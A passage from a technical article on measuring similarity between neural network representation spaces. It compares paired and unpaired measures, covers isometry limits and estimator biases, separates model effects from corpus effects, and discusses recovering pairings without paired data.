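RTD, which uses the pairs, did much better than IMD, which doesn't, on clusters and equally well on rings. This gives the critics some support. But CKA also uses the pairs and did worse than IMD on both, so the choice of what to measure mattered at least as much as having the pairs.

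IMD's poor result on clusters may come from its weighting rather than from the missing pairs. The number of clusters is a property of each cloud alone, so a method that counted long-lived components could find it without pairs. Testing how much pairs help would require comparing the same measure with and without them. The torus experiments came close to this, and in them the paired log-Euclidean distance and its unpaired bound, LES, followed the same trends.

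In their experiments, Wang and Hu compare paired measures with one another. They introduce a symmetric form of RTD because the original can give very different values depending on which model comes first. The new form compares the smaller distance in each pair with the larger. For the toy models, the shortest network for the larger distances has length 3 + 4 + 5 = 12, so the simplified symmetric score is 12 − 4 = 8.

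They also propose normalised topological similarity (NTS), a rank correlation between the orders in which inputs merge in the two models. It ranges from −1 to 1, and the version based on merge times gives −0.48 for the toy models.

The results are mixed even within this group. When Wang and Hu split one cluster of 300 points into between 2 and 12 clusters, the symmetric score and NTS followed the change, CKA hardly changed, and RTD-lite moved in the wrong direction. On ten small image networks, CKA and NTS both showed layers becoming less similar the further apart they were. The RTD family did not show this pattern, and sometimes placed the first layer closer to the last layer than a middle layer was. NTS and the RTD family both changed sharply at the final pooling layer, which averages over the image, but CKA did not. Wang and Hu used 500 inputs because full RTD would have taken several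 days on 1,000.

The same pattern appeared in a comparison of 17 language models on 1,000 questions with answers. CKA was above 0.8 for most pairs of models outside the Llama family, which made it hard to tell other families apart. It was also low between a DeepSeek model and the Qwen models it descends from, while one version of NTS detected the relationship. However, NTS worked well only after Wang and Hu rescaled every coordinate, and they chose the layer that separated the models best.

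Paired examples also let a researcher trace a difference back to particular inputs, which no unpaired summary can do. RTD allows this because the components behind its score correspond to those inputs. Wang and Hu traced the largest discrepancy between the DeepSeek model and Qwen2.5-Math-7B to two questions about which relatives a person may not marry, one about Canada and the other about the United Kingdom.

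## What do equal and unequal summaries prove?

The tests with known answers show how often a summary picks out the right layer, language or model. They don't settle what follows when two summaries agree or disagree. Three statements about two models form a chain, and each implies the next:

1. Every two inputs are the same distance apart in both models.
2. The two spaces are isometric.
3. The two spaces have equal global summaries.

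If two models place the same inputs at the same distances from each other, then pairing each input with itself is an isometry, so the two spaces are isometric. Isometric spaces have equal summaries, provided the summary depends only on distances. Unequal summaries therefore prove that the spaces are not isometric, and so that the models don't place the same inputs at the same distances. Equal summaries prove much less, because spaces can have equal summaries without being isometric, and can be isometric even if the models place the same inputs at different distances.

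A difference in descriptors such as mean cosine similarity and IsoScore doesn't rule out isometry. Translating a point cloud changes its mean cosine similarity, and adding empty dimensions changes its IsoScore, but neither changes the distances between points.

### Equal distances, different shapes

The list of all distances within a cloud is one of the richest summaries we can compute without pairs, but it doesn't always determine the cloud. Mémoli and Needham (2020), in *Gromov-Monge Quasi-metrics and Distance Distributions*, give two sets of six points on a line:

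$$\{0,1,4,10,12,17\}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\{0,1,8,11,13,17\}.$$

In both sets, the 15 distances are the whole numbers from 1 to 13, plus 16 and 17, and each occurs once. The gaps between neighbouring points are 1, 3, 6, 2, 5 in the first set and 1, 7, 3, 2, 4 in the second, so no shift or reflection maps one set onto the other. The pair also refutes Sophie Piccard's 1939 claim, recounted in *Homometric sets in trees* (2013), that two sets of integers with the same distances must be congruent if no distance occurs twice.

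Uniformity and total variance depend only on the list of distances, so they can't separate the two sets. Mean component lifetime can't either, because the lifetimes are the gaps, which add up to 17 and average 3.4 in both sets. Persistence entropy depends on how the 17 units are divided among the gaps, so it differs slightly between the sets (1.45 and 1.43). This is a good reason to combine several descriptors in one signature, although a longer signature may still fail to separate some sets.

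Such pairs are easy to find among very regular shapes. *Distinguishing regular polygons, cycle graphs, and circular metric spaces* (2024) proves that if more than three points form a ring where distance depends only on the number of steps between them, a different space has the same list of distances. A square with sides of length 1 has four distances of 1 and two of √2. An equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, together with a fourth point at height 1 directly above one corner, has the same six distances. The square is flat and has an effective rank of 2, while the other shape is three-dimensional and has an effective rank of 2.58.

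Larger and smoother shapes have the same problem. Brinkman and Olver had conjectured that the distribution of distances along a well-behaved curve in the plane determines the curve. Mémoli and Needham disprove this with two curves built from a regular octagon. Each curve has identical triangular bumps on four of the eight sides, but on a different choice of sides. Every pair of sides in one curve can be matched with a pair in the other that has the same shapes and relative position, so the two curves have the same distribution of distances. The construction also works for polygons with many more sides and very shallow bumps, so two different curves with equal distance distributions can both be as close to a circle as we like. However, no other smooth closed curve without self-crossings has the same distance distribution as the circle itself.

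### Equal spectra and how rare they are

Different graphs can also have the same heat trace. The ring of four points from the discussion of diffusion and a star with one centre linked to three tips both have the normalised Laplacian eigenvalues 0, 1, 1 and 2. *A construction of cospectral graphs for the normalized Laplacian* (Butler and Grout, 2010) restates the general rule. If the points fall into two groups, and every point is linked to all the points in the other group and none in its own, the eigenvalues are one 0, one 2, and 1 for all the rest, whatever the sizes of the groups. The ring and the star therefore have the same heat trace at every time, and the IMD between them is zero, although the ring has a loop and one more edge than the star.

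The heat trace adds up the random walker's probabilities of being back at each of the four possible starting points, so it doesn't show how those probabilities vary from point to point. At *t* = 1, the probability is 0.468 for every point on the ring. On the star, it is 0.568 for the centre and 0.434 for each tip. The sum is 1.871 for both shapes.

Shnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that LES has the same limitation, and that it also cannot distinguish spaces whose first *K* eigenvalues agree. They add that such spaces usually require careful construction and are "rarely encountered in practice", especially in low dimensions.

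There is some support for this. Butler and Grout counted the graphs that share their normalised Laplacian spectrum with another graph. On four points, 2 of the 11 possible graphs do, but on nine points only 1,092 of 274,668 do, or 0.4%. But they also show how to replace a small part of a large graph without changing the spectrum, which produces very large families of graphs with equal spectra. For lists of distances, Mémoli and Needham cite a theorem by Boutin and Kemper. The points of any finite cloud can be moved by arbitrarily small amounts so that their distances determine the cloud completely. Two clouds with the same distances are also congruent if they are close enough together, though how close depends on the cloud.

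But the full list of distances contains far more numbers than the summaries people use. A thousand points in 768 dimensions have 472,704 degrees of freedom, not counting shifts, rotations and reflections. The 499,500 distances between them are enough to determine a typical cloud up to those same motions. LES keeps at most 500 eigenvalues in the experiments, and UTS keeps far fewer numbers. There are therefore generally hundreds of thousands of independent ways to deform the cloud without changing its LES descriptor. The reply is reasonable if it means that two unrelated spaces seldom happen to have the same spectrum, but it does not follow that two spaces with equal descriptors are probably isometric.

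The condition about low dimensions also matters because the intrinsic dimension of the text embeddings in the UTS study averages about 20. In practice, researchers never see exactly equal summaries, only small distances between them. Shnitzer and colleagues report that LES stays close to zero for different samples from the same surface. This supports the claim that isometric spaces have equal summaries, but not the claim that spaces with equal summaries are isometric.

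### The same shape with the labels moved

As with toy models A and B, two isometric spaces can put different inputs in the same places. How much this matters depends on which inputs move. Suppose model R puts four words at the corners of a 1-by-3 rectangle, with the animals at one end and the vehicles at the other. Models S and T are the same as R, except that S swaps dog with car and T swaps dog with truck.

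| Word | Model R | Model S | Model T |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| dog | (0, 1) | (3, 0) | (3, 1) |
| car | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 0) |
| truck | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |

All three clouds consist of the same four points. Every global summary agrees, whether it uses distances, variances, topology or heat, and so would any summary that someone might invent later. The paired measures disagree:

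| Compared with model R | Model S | Model T |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Rank correlation of distances | 0.5 | −1 |
| Words that keep their nearest neighbour | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

After centring, the long coordinate is ±1.5 and the short one ±0.5, so their sums of squares over the four words are 9 and 1, and the denominator of CKA is 9² + 1² = 82. Each coordinate divides the words into two pairs, and a coordinate from one model and a coordinate from another contribute to the numerator only if they make the same division. The long coordinate in model R and the short one in model S both separate cat and dog from car and truck. The short coordinate in R and the long one in S also make the same division as each other. The numerator is therefore 9 × 1 + 1 × 9 = 18, and CKA between R and S is 18/82. Models R and T share only the division made by the short coordinate, so their CKA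 is 1/82.

The two swaps also have different consequences for anyone using the vectors. In model S, a straight line still separates the animals from the vehicles, but in a different direction. S is a linear transformation of R, obtained by exchanging the two coordinates, multiplying the new first one by 3 and dividing the new second one by 3. In model T, cat and dog are at opposite corners, so no straight line can separate them from car and truck. Global summaries can't distinguish a swap that keeps animals and vehicles linearly separable from one that doesn't.

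Rearrangements like this can also occur in trained networks. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that have one vector for each input and one for each possible answer. The dot product of the two determines how probable the answer is. Many image classifiers and language models work this way in their last step. Nielsen and colleagues construct a second model from the first by moving its clusters of input vectors to new positions and moving the answer vectors along with them. As they make the answer vectors in both models longer, the models become more certain of the same answers, and the average difference between their output probabilities shrinks towards zero. The input vectors stay fixed during this lengthening, and no linear map takes one model's arrangement of them to the other's.

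If the clusters are similar in size and shape, a rearrangement like this would hardly change the overall cloud, so global summaries could miss it. Nielsen and colleagues also trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and found that some performed about equally well but had quite dissimilar representations, apparently for a similar reason.

### A stretched axis

Summaries can also differ widely when neither model has lost information. Stretching the short side of model R's rectangle threefold makes it a square and raises the effective rank from 1.38 to 2, but a linear reader can undo the stretch by dividing that coordinate by three. Kornblith and colleagues describe the same effect inside a network, where the inverse change to the next layer's weights can cancel any invertible linear change to a layer's output.

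The heat trace can change just as much. If 10,000 points are scattered evenly over a square and one coordinate is multiplied by a million, each point's nearest neighbours become those closest to it in that coordinate, however far away they are in the other. The neighbour graph becomes a long, thin chain. A random walk returns to its starting point more often on a chain than on a surface, so the heat trace rises. The TwoNN estimate of dimension falls from about 2 to about 1. A linear reader can still recover both coordinates.

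Two models with identical outputs can still have unequal summaries. Nielsen and colleagues restate a theorem for the kind of model they study. If two such models have vectors with the same number of dimensions, one model's vectors span the whole space, and both models give every answer the same probability on every input, then an invertible linear map relates their representations. That map may stretch some axes and compress others, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the spaces are isometric. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that independently trained models will almost never have exactly equal outputs, even when they learn from the same data.

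However, stretching is sometimes harmful. Kornblith and colleagues note that gradient descent, the usual training method, learns first along the directions in which its input varies most. A reader that trains only briefly may therefore pick up a feature on a stretched axis and miss the same feature on a compressed one. They also found that networks trained from different random starts share their largest directions of variance, which suggests that scale is part of what networks learn. Effective rank indicates how prominent different features are, but it can't show whether a feature is present.

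### What a gap rules out

A gap between summaries proves most when the summary gives a lower bound on a true distance between spaces. IMD and LES are motivated by bounds of this kind. Another such bound compares the distributions of all pairwise distances. Pick two points at random from a cloud, and let *U*⁻¹(*s*) be the distance that a share *s* of such pairs do not exceed. Define *V*⁻¹(*s*) in the same way for the other cloud. Then

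$$\mathrm{GW}_p\ \ge\ \frac12\Bigl(\int_0^1\bigl|U^{-1}(s)-V^{-1}(s)\bigr|^p\,ds\Bigr)^{1/p}.$$

For two clouds with the same number of points, this means sorting both lists of distances from shortest to longest and comparing them entry by entry.

For example, we can compare the 1-by-3 rectangle with a square whose diagonals are the same length, which gives the square sides of √5 ≈ 2.24. The sorted distances differ by 0.5 on average over all 16 ordered pairs of corners, including each corner with itself, so GW₁ is at least 0.25. Matching the corners in order around the two shapes gives exactly 0.25, so the bound equals the true distance here.

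With real data we have only samples, and two samples from the same space almost never have identical distances. In *Gromov-Wasserstein Distance based Object Matching*, Weitkamp, Proksch and colleagues (2020) turn the bound into a statistical test. They work out how the gap between two independent samples behaves when the spaces are isometric, and use resampling to find a threshold that the gap would then rarely exceed by chance. A gap above the threshold is evidence that the spaces are not isometric. Leaving out the shortest and longest distances makes the test less sensitive to outliers.

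An ordinary test that treats the distances as independent observations would greatly understate the uncertainty. A thousand points produce 499,500 distances, but each point appears in 999 of them, so the distances are not independent. In the results of Weitkamp and colleagues, the uncertainty shrinks at a rate set by the number of points, not by the much larger number of distances.

*Gromov-Wasserstein Barycenter Surrogates* (2026) extends the test to many spaces by comparing each space's distribution of distances with a common average. For 27 models, this takes 27 comparisons instead of 351. The theory also allows the samples from different spaces to depend on one another, as they would if all the models processed the same documents.

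Either test can miss a real difference, because different spaces can have the same distribution of distances. *Discrete Gromov-Wasserstein Duality* (Rioux, Marks and colleagues, 2026) bases a test on the Gromov-Wasserstein distance and applies it to distributions over graphs with a fixed number of nodes. This distance is zero only for isometric spaces, so it avoids the problem, but computing it requires a search for the best coupling.

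A test that finds no difference may have used too few points. With enough points, it will probably reject isometry for any two independently trained models, since there is no reason to expect their geometry to agree exactly. The size of the gap is then more useful than whether the test rejects. A large lower bound means that every possible matching distorts the distances by at least that much, but the true distance could still be large when the bound is small.

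### From pairs of points to whole tables

We can learn more from unpaired clouds with the DMW statistic from *Distance-Matrix Wasserstein Statistics for Scalable Gromov–Wasserstein Learning*. It compares tables of pairwise distances from random groups of *n* points. At *n* = 2, this is the same as comparing distributions of distances. At *n* = 3, each table records the side lengths of a triangle.

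Comparing triangles is enough to tell the earlier examples apart. Any three corners of the square form a triangle with sides 1, 1 and √2. The other shape with the same six distances also contains an equilateral triangle and one with sides 1, √2 and √2. In the first of the six-point sets, the points 0, 1 and 4 give the distances 1, 3 and 4. All three distances also occur in the second set, but no three of its points give all of them.

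DMW never decreases as *n* grows, so moving up the hierarchy loses no information. If two spaces have the same distribution of tables for every *n*, they are isometric, a result that goes back to Gromov and Vershik. The whole hierarchy therefore contains everything that can be learned about a space from its distances, without pairing any points.

This guarantee is hard to use in practice. The gap between DMW and the Gromov-Wasserstein distance is at most twice the combined error from replacing each space with *n* random points. In a space of dimension *d* above 2, the standard bound on that error shrinks as *n*^(−1/*d*). For *d* = 20, roughly the average intrinsic dimension of text embeddings, halving the bound requires about a million times as many points per table. The actual gap may be much smaller than the bound, but this isn't guaranteed.

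One experiment used noisy circles and ellipses and a fixed number of sampled tables. The difference from a high-order reference value fell from about 0.031 at *n* = 2 to 0.017 at *n* = 12, but the estimates remained noisy, and the total error was smallest at an intermediate *n*. The graph classification experiments therefore combine small tables, mostly with two to six points.

With enough clouds, a test that combines several table sizes can detect small differences in shape. In a comparison of groups of slightly flattened circles with groups of true circles, one such test detected the difference in 2.5% of trials with eight clouds per group and in 97.5% with 96. When there was no difference, it wrongly reported one in about 5% of trials, as intended.

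None of this helps with models R, S and T, because their tables have the same distribution for every *n*. Drawing more points at a time reveals more about the shape, but the data doesn't include the words. Any statistic of this kind can establish at most that an isometry exists. For the rectangle there are four, because it looks the same after a half turn or a reflection in either axis. At most one of them can match every word with itself, and between R and S none does.

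Irregular shapes allow fewer isometries, but even a unique isometry can be wrong. The toy models A and B, with points at −3, −1, 0 and 4, have exactly one isometry between them, and it matches every input with the wrong partner. Only experiments can show whether real embedding spaces are irregular enough, and similar enough, for the best geometric match to be the right one.

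## Does a difference come from the models or from the data?

Unequal summaries prove that two spaces are not isometric, but they don't explain why. If model A has embedded legal documents and model B medical ones, the two clouds would probably differ even if A and B were the same model. Write *T*(*M*, *D*, *n*) for the value of a descriptor computed from *n* points of corpus *D* under model *M*. The gap we observe is

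$$T(B,D_2,n_2)-T(A,D_1,n_1).$$

A difference between two representation spaces can come from the models, the corpora, or the samples, which may differ in size as well as by chance.

A model can also hide a difference in the data. Tsitsulin and colleagues used the heat trace at long times to judge how many clusters several image collections contain. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, yet their curves nearly met at long times. The researchers attributed this to Inception, the pretrained network that turned the images into vectors, because it doesn't separate the classes of CIFAR-100 well. The similar curves therefore didn't mean that the two collections had similar numbers of classes.

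### Which descriptors follow the model?

Rottach and colleagues compared descriptors across every combination of 27 models and 11 corpora. IsoScore differed clearly between models but varied little when the same model embedded a different corpus. The TwoNN dimension behaved more like a property of the corpus.

The model-identification test supports this for TwoNN, which identified the right model slightly less often than guessing would. But IsoScore alone reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.11. A descriptor can be steady across corpora and still fail to identify a model, because several models may have similar values. The division into model markers and corpus markers also rests on inspection of plots. Since the grid of models and corpora is complete, an analysis of variance could show how much of each descriptor's variation comes from the model and how much from the corpus.

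If two models have embedded different corpora, a gap in IsoScore is better evidence of a difference between the models than a gap in TwoNN. TwoNN is more useful for comparing two corpora under one model. But IsoScore's denominator includes the number of dimensions in the vectors, so some of what it reveals about a model is just that number.

Some forms of normalisation can remove the effect of the corpus. Rottach and colleagues write that normalising across datasets makes some descriptors less discriminative, which they accept because they are mainly interested in models. Their main formula can't have that effect, because it divides every value by one overall maximum. The TwoNN values run from 4.7 to 37.0 before the division and from 0.13 to 1 after it, so the largest is still about eight times the smallest. They also mention dividing by a separate maximum for each corpus. This would cancel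 any factor by which a corpus raises or lowers the values of all models equally, but it would also make the signatures useless for comparing corpora.

The accuracy of model identification stayed between 0.65 and 0.66 across four ways of scaling the descriptors. This is little evidence of how scaling affects the distance between signatures, because rescaling a descriptor hardly affects a random forest but directly changes a sum of differences.

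### How sample size changes a descriptor

A corpus can also affect a descriptor by being small. Rottach and colleagues cap the sample size for each descriptor, but several of their corpora contain fewer documents than the cap.

| Descriptor | Largest sample | Corpora smaller than this (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude area | 5,000 | 1 |
| Persistence entropy | 20,000 | 3 |
| TwoNN dimension | 50,000 | 5 |
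| Effective rank | 100,000 | 6 |
| IsoScore | 500,000 | 7 |

The smallest corpus, a medical collection called NFCorpus, has about 3,600 documents. In the scaling tests, average pairwise distances stabilized quickly, effective rank began to stabilize only after about 10,000 points, and magnitude area kept growing with the sample. Three of the corpora have fewer than 10,000 documents, so their effective ranks may be too low. The maximum possible persistence entropy also depends on the number of points. If the published values count only components, as they seem to, the maximum is 11.8 for NFCorpus and 14.3 for a sample of 20,000.

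Rottach and colleagues attribute part of the variation in TwoNN estimates between corpora to corpus size, arguing that larger collections are more complex. The estimator could also cause some of this variation, because adding points brings nearest neighbours closer together, and TwoNN then picks up directions of variation that were previously too narrow to matter. Capelli (2026), in *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates*, measured this effect on simulations of a small molecule, alanine dipeptide. He described each configuration by the distances between ten atoms, which have 24 independent directions of variation. The estimate rose from 7.6 with 100 configurations to 15.6 with 200,000, and it was still rising.

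Capelli also derived how fast the estimate should approach its limit. In *d* dimensions, the typical distance *r* to the nearest neighbour shrinks as *N*^(−1/*d*), where *N* is the number of points. TwoNN assumes constant density around each point. If the density rises smoothly in one direction, it falls in the opposite direction, so to first order the two errors cancel within a ball. The remaining error is proportional to *r*², which gives

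$$\mathrm{ID}(N)\approx \mathrm{ID}_\infty + C\,N^{-2/\mathrm{ID}_\infty}.$$

For a limit of 24, the error shrinks as *N*^(−1/12), so halving it takes 4,096 times as many points. Fitting this curve to the simulations gave a limit of 24.8. Adding one further correction term gave 23.5, and adding two gave 25.3. All three are close to the true value, although no direct estimate exceeded 15.6.

In the simplest of these fits, going from 3,600 to 50,000 points raises the estimate for the molecule from about 12.0 to 14.5. A similar shift in the UTS data would explain only a small part of the range from 4.7 to 37.0, though text embeddings may behave differently. Recomputing TwoNN on 3,600 documents from every corpus would show how much corpus size matters.

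### Bias that equal samples don't remove

Sample sizes must match, but even then dimension estimates can be biased differently for two models, partly because of noise. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) treats TwoNN values as lower bounds, because the number of points needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the dimension. With noisy data, however, TwoNN can overestimate the dimension. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tested it on 500 noisy points from spheres of known dimension, placed in a 32-dimensional space to match the conditions of the actual measurements. The estimates were too high by factors of roughly 2 to 18, with a circle estimated at 18.7 dimensions. The mean error exceeded a limit of 50% set in advance, so the paper draws no conclusions from its dimension estimates.

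Capelli's derivation explains why noise raises the dimension estimate. Moderate noise in many coordinates adds about the same amount to every squared distance. Suppose a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1 and 1.2. Adding 1 to both squared distances changes the distances to 1.41 and 1.56, and their ratio falls from 1.20 to 1.10. Ratios closer to 1 indicate a higher dimension, so if this happened at every point, the estimate would nearly double.

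Schulte and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that even relative comparisons of intrinsic dimension estimates can mislead. Nearly all network layers are Lipschitz maps, which stretch distances by at most a fixed factor and so can't raise a dataset's intrinsic dimension. Yet estimates typically rise in the early layers, both in image networks and in the three language models they tested on 10,000 prompts. The estimates' bias must therefore change from layer to layer. Schulte and Rügamer also found that the estimates closely followed the entropy of the eigenvalues, which is used to compute effective rank.

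That match doesn't seem to carry over to comparisons between embedding models. In the UTS study, effective rank was the best single descriptor for identifying a model, while TwoNN was useless for this. The theorem concerns dimension as distances approach zero, a limit no finite sample reaches. TwoNN can still describe how neighbours are arranged at a given sample size, as long as a gap between two models isn't taken as a difference in their true dimensions.

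The participation ratio has a bias that is easier to predict. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that with *P* inputs and *Q* neurons sampled from larger populations, the measured value is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}}\approx\frac1P+\frac1Q+\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}}.$$

The rule assumes that all three quantities are large, that the rows of the centred matrix have similar lengths, and that its columns do too. With an embedding model we see every coordinate, so we can drop the 1/*Q* term. The table shows what the rest of the formula gives for two models whose true values are 100 and 1,000.

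| Inputs | Measured, true value 100 | Measured, true value 1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 83 | 333 | 4.0 |
| 3,600 | 97 | 783 | 8.0 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 990 | 9.9 |

Both models have the same number of inputs in each row, but the estimate drops more for the one with more dimensions. With 500 inputs, a tenfold difference looks fourfold. IsoScore has the same bias because it is a rescaled participation ratio.

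The error arises because the denominator of the participation ratio averages the squared dot products of all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself. The self-pairs have large values and make up a bigger share of the pairs when the sample is small. Chun and colleagues remove the bias by averaging only over pairs of distinct inputs, with similar corrections for the numerator and for centring. They tested this on the last layer of a Llama 3 model, using up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. Their estimate barely changed with the number of sentences, while the ordinary estimate was much too low for small samples. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate still showed the broad rise and fall of dimension across layers but missed finer features.

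Noise pushes the participation ratio the other way, because it adds some variance in every direction. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes both biases in a study that represents each token by its average vector over many contexts. The variance behind the noise differed by a factor of seven hundred between random seeds, so an uncorrected comparison could have ranked the seeds by noise. Splitting the contexts into two halves and computing the covariance between them corrects for this, because noise that is independent in the two halves averages out. Ordinary embeddings don't have this source of noise, because the same text always gets the same vector.

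### How stable are IMD and LES?

Another problem is that a distance can't be negative. Two samples from the same space almost never give identical curves or spectra, so the average distance between them is above zero, and averaging more comparisons doesn't lower it. Tsitsulin and colleagues accept that IMD has no unbiased estimator. They computed it at different sample sizes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and report that it doesn't "diverge too much" as samples grow. The values drifted slightly more with approximate nearest neighbours.

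To check LES on their tori, Shnitzer and colleagues measured the distance between the doughnut and its three-dimensional counterpart at several sample sizes and divided each result by the value at 10,000 points. The ratios for LES stayed closest to 1, even for fairly small samples. Noisy embeddings may give less stable results, because the small eigenvalues that LES weights heavily may depend on the sample.

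When two datasets differ in size, Shnitzer and colleagues prefer to compare the same number of leading eigenvalues from each, because removing points might distort the geometry. Their layer-matching test gives this some support, since LES lost almost no accuracy on overlapping subsets of different sizes. For larger differences in size, it seems safer to draw many random subsamples from the bigger dataset, each the size of the smaller one, and average the results. If the two approaches disagree, sample size accounts for part of the measured difference.

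### Baselines for a gap

Shuffling the rows gives a chance level for a paired score but doesn't change a global summary. For a global summary, we can estimate the gap that sampling error alone produces by splitting one model's points at random into two halves, computing the gap between them, and repeating this with many different splits. A gap between two models is larger than sampling error can easily explain if it exceeds, say, 95% of these values. Smaller samples are noisier, so the comparison between models should also use samples the size of these halves.

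Repeating a calculation with new random seeds doesn't always show how much the result would change with different documents of the same kind. Rottach and colleagues computed every signature with three seeds, but the sample limit for each descriptor is at least 5,000 points, and NFCorpus has only about 3,600. All three samples therefore contain the whole corpus, and any variation between the signatures comes from randomness in the algorithms.

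A second baseline is the gap between two corpora under one model. If model A's effective rank changes by 400 between legal and medical texts, a gap of 300 between A on legal texts and B on medical texts is no reason to think that the models differ. Tsitsulin and colleagues used this kind of baseline in an experiment with blurred images. They divided each measure by its distance between CIFAR-10 (photographs) and MNIST (handwritten digits), so that 1 meant "as different as photographs and digits". They also marked the distance between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are much more similar. These two reference points let readers compare measures that have different units.

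A third baseline is a space with no structure. For the heat trace, Tsitsulin and colleagues used an Erdős–Rényi graph, which joins points at random. They rejected the simplest choice, a graph without edges, because dividing by its trace only averages over the points. Computing the random graph's exact spectrum for every sample would take a lot of computation, so they assume its eigenvalues are evenly spaced between 1 − 2/√*k* and 1 + 2/√*k*, where *k* is the average number of edges per point. For *k* = 5, this range is 0.11 to 1.89, and the trace at *t* = 1 is about 0.42 per point.

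Dividing a dataset's heat trace by this value removes the direct effect of the number of points, since both traces grow in proportion to it. The ratio shows how much more often heat returns to its starting point than it would in a random graph. At *t* = 10, the celebrity photographs differed most from the random graph. The correction is approximate, partly because the neighbour graphs in IMD have at least five edges at every point and usually average more. A large departure from the random graph shows that a dataset has structure but, unlike the noise floor, doesn't show whether two datasets differ by more than chance.

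### Two models and two corpora

The direct way to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the data is to run both models on both corpora. The following effective ranks are invented, and we assume each is computed from 10,000 documents.

| | Legal texts | Medical texts |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 | 500 |
| Model B | 1,000 | 560 |

In the full grid, model B uses more directions than model A on both corpora, with 1,000 against 900 on the legal texts and 560 against 500 on the medical ones. Someone who has only A's legal embeddings and B's medical ones would compare 900 with 560 and conclude that B uses far fewer. With A's medical embeddings and B's legal ones, they would conclude that B uses 500 more.

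To separate the effects, average the difference between the models over the corpora, and the difference between the corpora over the models:

$$\text{model effect}=\tfrac12\bigl[(1000-900)+(560-500)\bigr]=80,$$

$$\text{corpus effect}=\tfrac12\bigl[(500-900)+(560-1000)\bigr]=-420.$$

The two effects add up to −340, which is the naive gap between 900 and 560. The naive gap equals this sum for any four numbers, so effects with opposite signs can cancel and make two very different models look the same.

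The difference between the models is 100 on legal texts and 60 on medical ones. This change of −40 is the interaction, the part of the model effect that depends on the corpus. Suppose repeated sampling gives each cell a standard error of 10, and the errors are independent. The model effect, averaged over the two corpora, is 80 with a standard error of 10, which is clearly above the noise. The interaction has a standard error of 20, so −40 is a borderline result.

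The interaction also depends on the scale. Model B's value is 11% higher on legal texts and 12% higher on medical texts, so the interaction almost disappears on a logarithmic scale. If a corpus multiplies every model's effective rank by about the same factor, logarithms are the better choice. Dividing by the maximum for each corpus would also work, and would give model A scores of 0.90 and 0.89 and model B a score of 1 on both. But this division requires at least one model that has embedded both corpora. With only the two cells of the naive comparison, each value would be the maximum for its corpus, so both models would score 1.

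The same arithmetic works for LES, because its descriptor is a list of logarithms that we can subtract entry by entry, and for heat traces, which we can subtract at each time. It doesn't work for the final distances, because they no longer include the direction of a difference. To compare two models, Rottach and colleagues compute the distance between them on each corpus and then average over the 11 corpora. This keeps differences between corpora from counting as differences between models.

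In a complete grid, both models have embedded the same documents, so each point has a known partner and a point-wise measure could replace an unpaired one. The grid is still useful for unpaired methods when the parties are allowed to exchange only summaries, or when the aim is to learn how a descriptor behaves before using it on data without pairs.

### When one model cannot be queried

Sometimes we have only model B's vectors, as with a stolen or archived database. If we know which texts they encode, we can embed the same texts with model A. This fills one column of the grid and lets us compare the models fairly on that corpus, but it doesn't show how they compare on others.

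If the texts are unknown, we can't measure the corpus effect, but we can estimate how large it might be. We can do this by running model A on many collections that plausibly resemble the unknown one, each with the same number of documents. In the invented example, suppose 12 medical collections give model A effective ranks between 430 and 610. Model B's 560 is within that range, so it gives no reason to think B is a different model. A value of 900 would be far outside the range and would suggest a different model or an unusual corpus.

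The number of reference collections limits how low the false alarm rate can be. If the unknown corpus is the same kind of collection as the other 12 and the model is A, the corpus's value is equally likely to take any of the 13 places in the ranking, so it will be the highest or lowest 2 times out of 13, or 15% of the time. Lowering this false alarm rate to 5% takes 39 reference collections. If the unknown corpus is of a different kind, the calculation doesn't apply.

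With several candidate models, we can give each its own reference range and see which fits best across many descriptors. The UTS classifier did something similar when it identified models on unseen corpora, but only because all 27 candidates could be queried on other corpora. If nobody has ever been able to query a model, we can still reject candidates whose ranges don't fit, but a candidate that fits well may be wrong because the right model may not be on the list.

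## Can the missing pairs be recovered from geometry alone?

The best geometric match between toy models A and B pairs every input incorrectly, but many researchers expect such failures to be rare in practice. If two models arrange their inputs in nearly the same irregular shape, the best match may well be the true pairing. We could then compute CKA or neighbour overlap and would not need summaries.

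Searching for the pairing inflates similarity scores computed on the recovered pairs. A search for the pairing with the highest CKA returns a value at least as high as the true pairing's. For the toy models, it returns 1, while the true pairing gives 0.001. Shuffling the rows doesn't provide a chance baseline, because the search undoes the shuffle. A high score on recovered pairs is therefore weak evidence that the spaces are similar until something else confirms the pairing.

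### Translating words without a dictionary

Word translation was the first test of the idea. In 2013, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever found that a linear transformation learned from a small dictionary could map word vectors from one language to another. In *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) used no dictionary or parallel text. They proposed translations from the best soft matching between two vocabularies under the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. *Geometry-aware Domain Adaptation for Unsupervised Alignment of Word Embeddings* (2020) reports better bilingual mappings from another search over soft matchings.

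Words are easier to match without paired examples than sentences are. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, points out that vocabularies are small and closed, that most words have a counterpart in the other language, and that many methods also use word frequencies or words that both languages share. Collections of sentences lack these advantages, and two collections may have no sentences in common.

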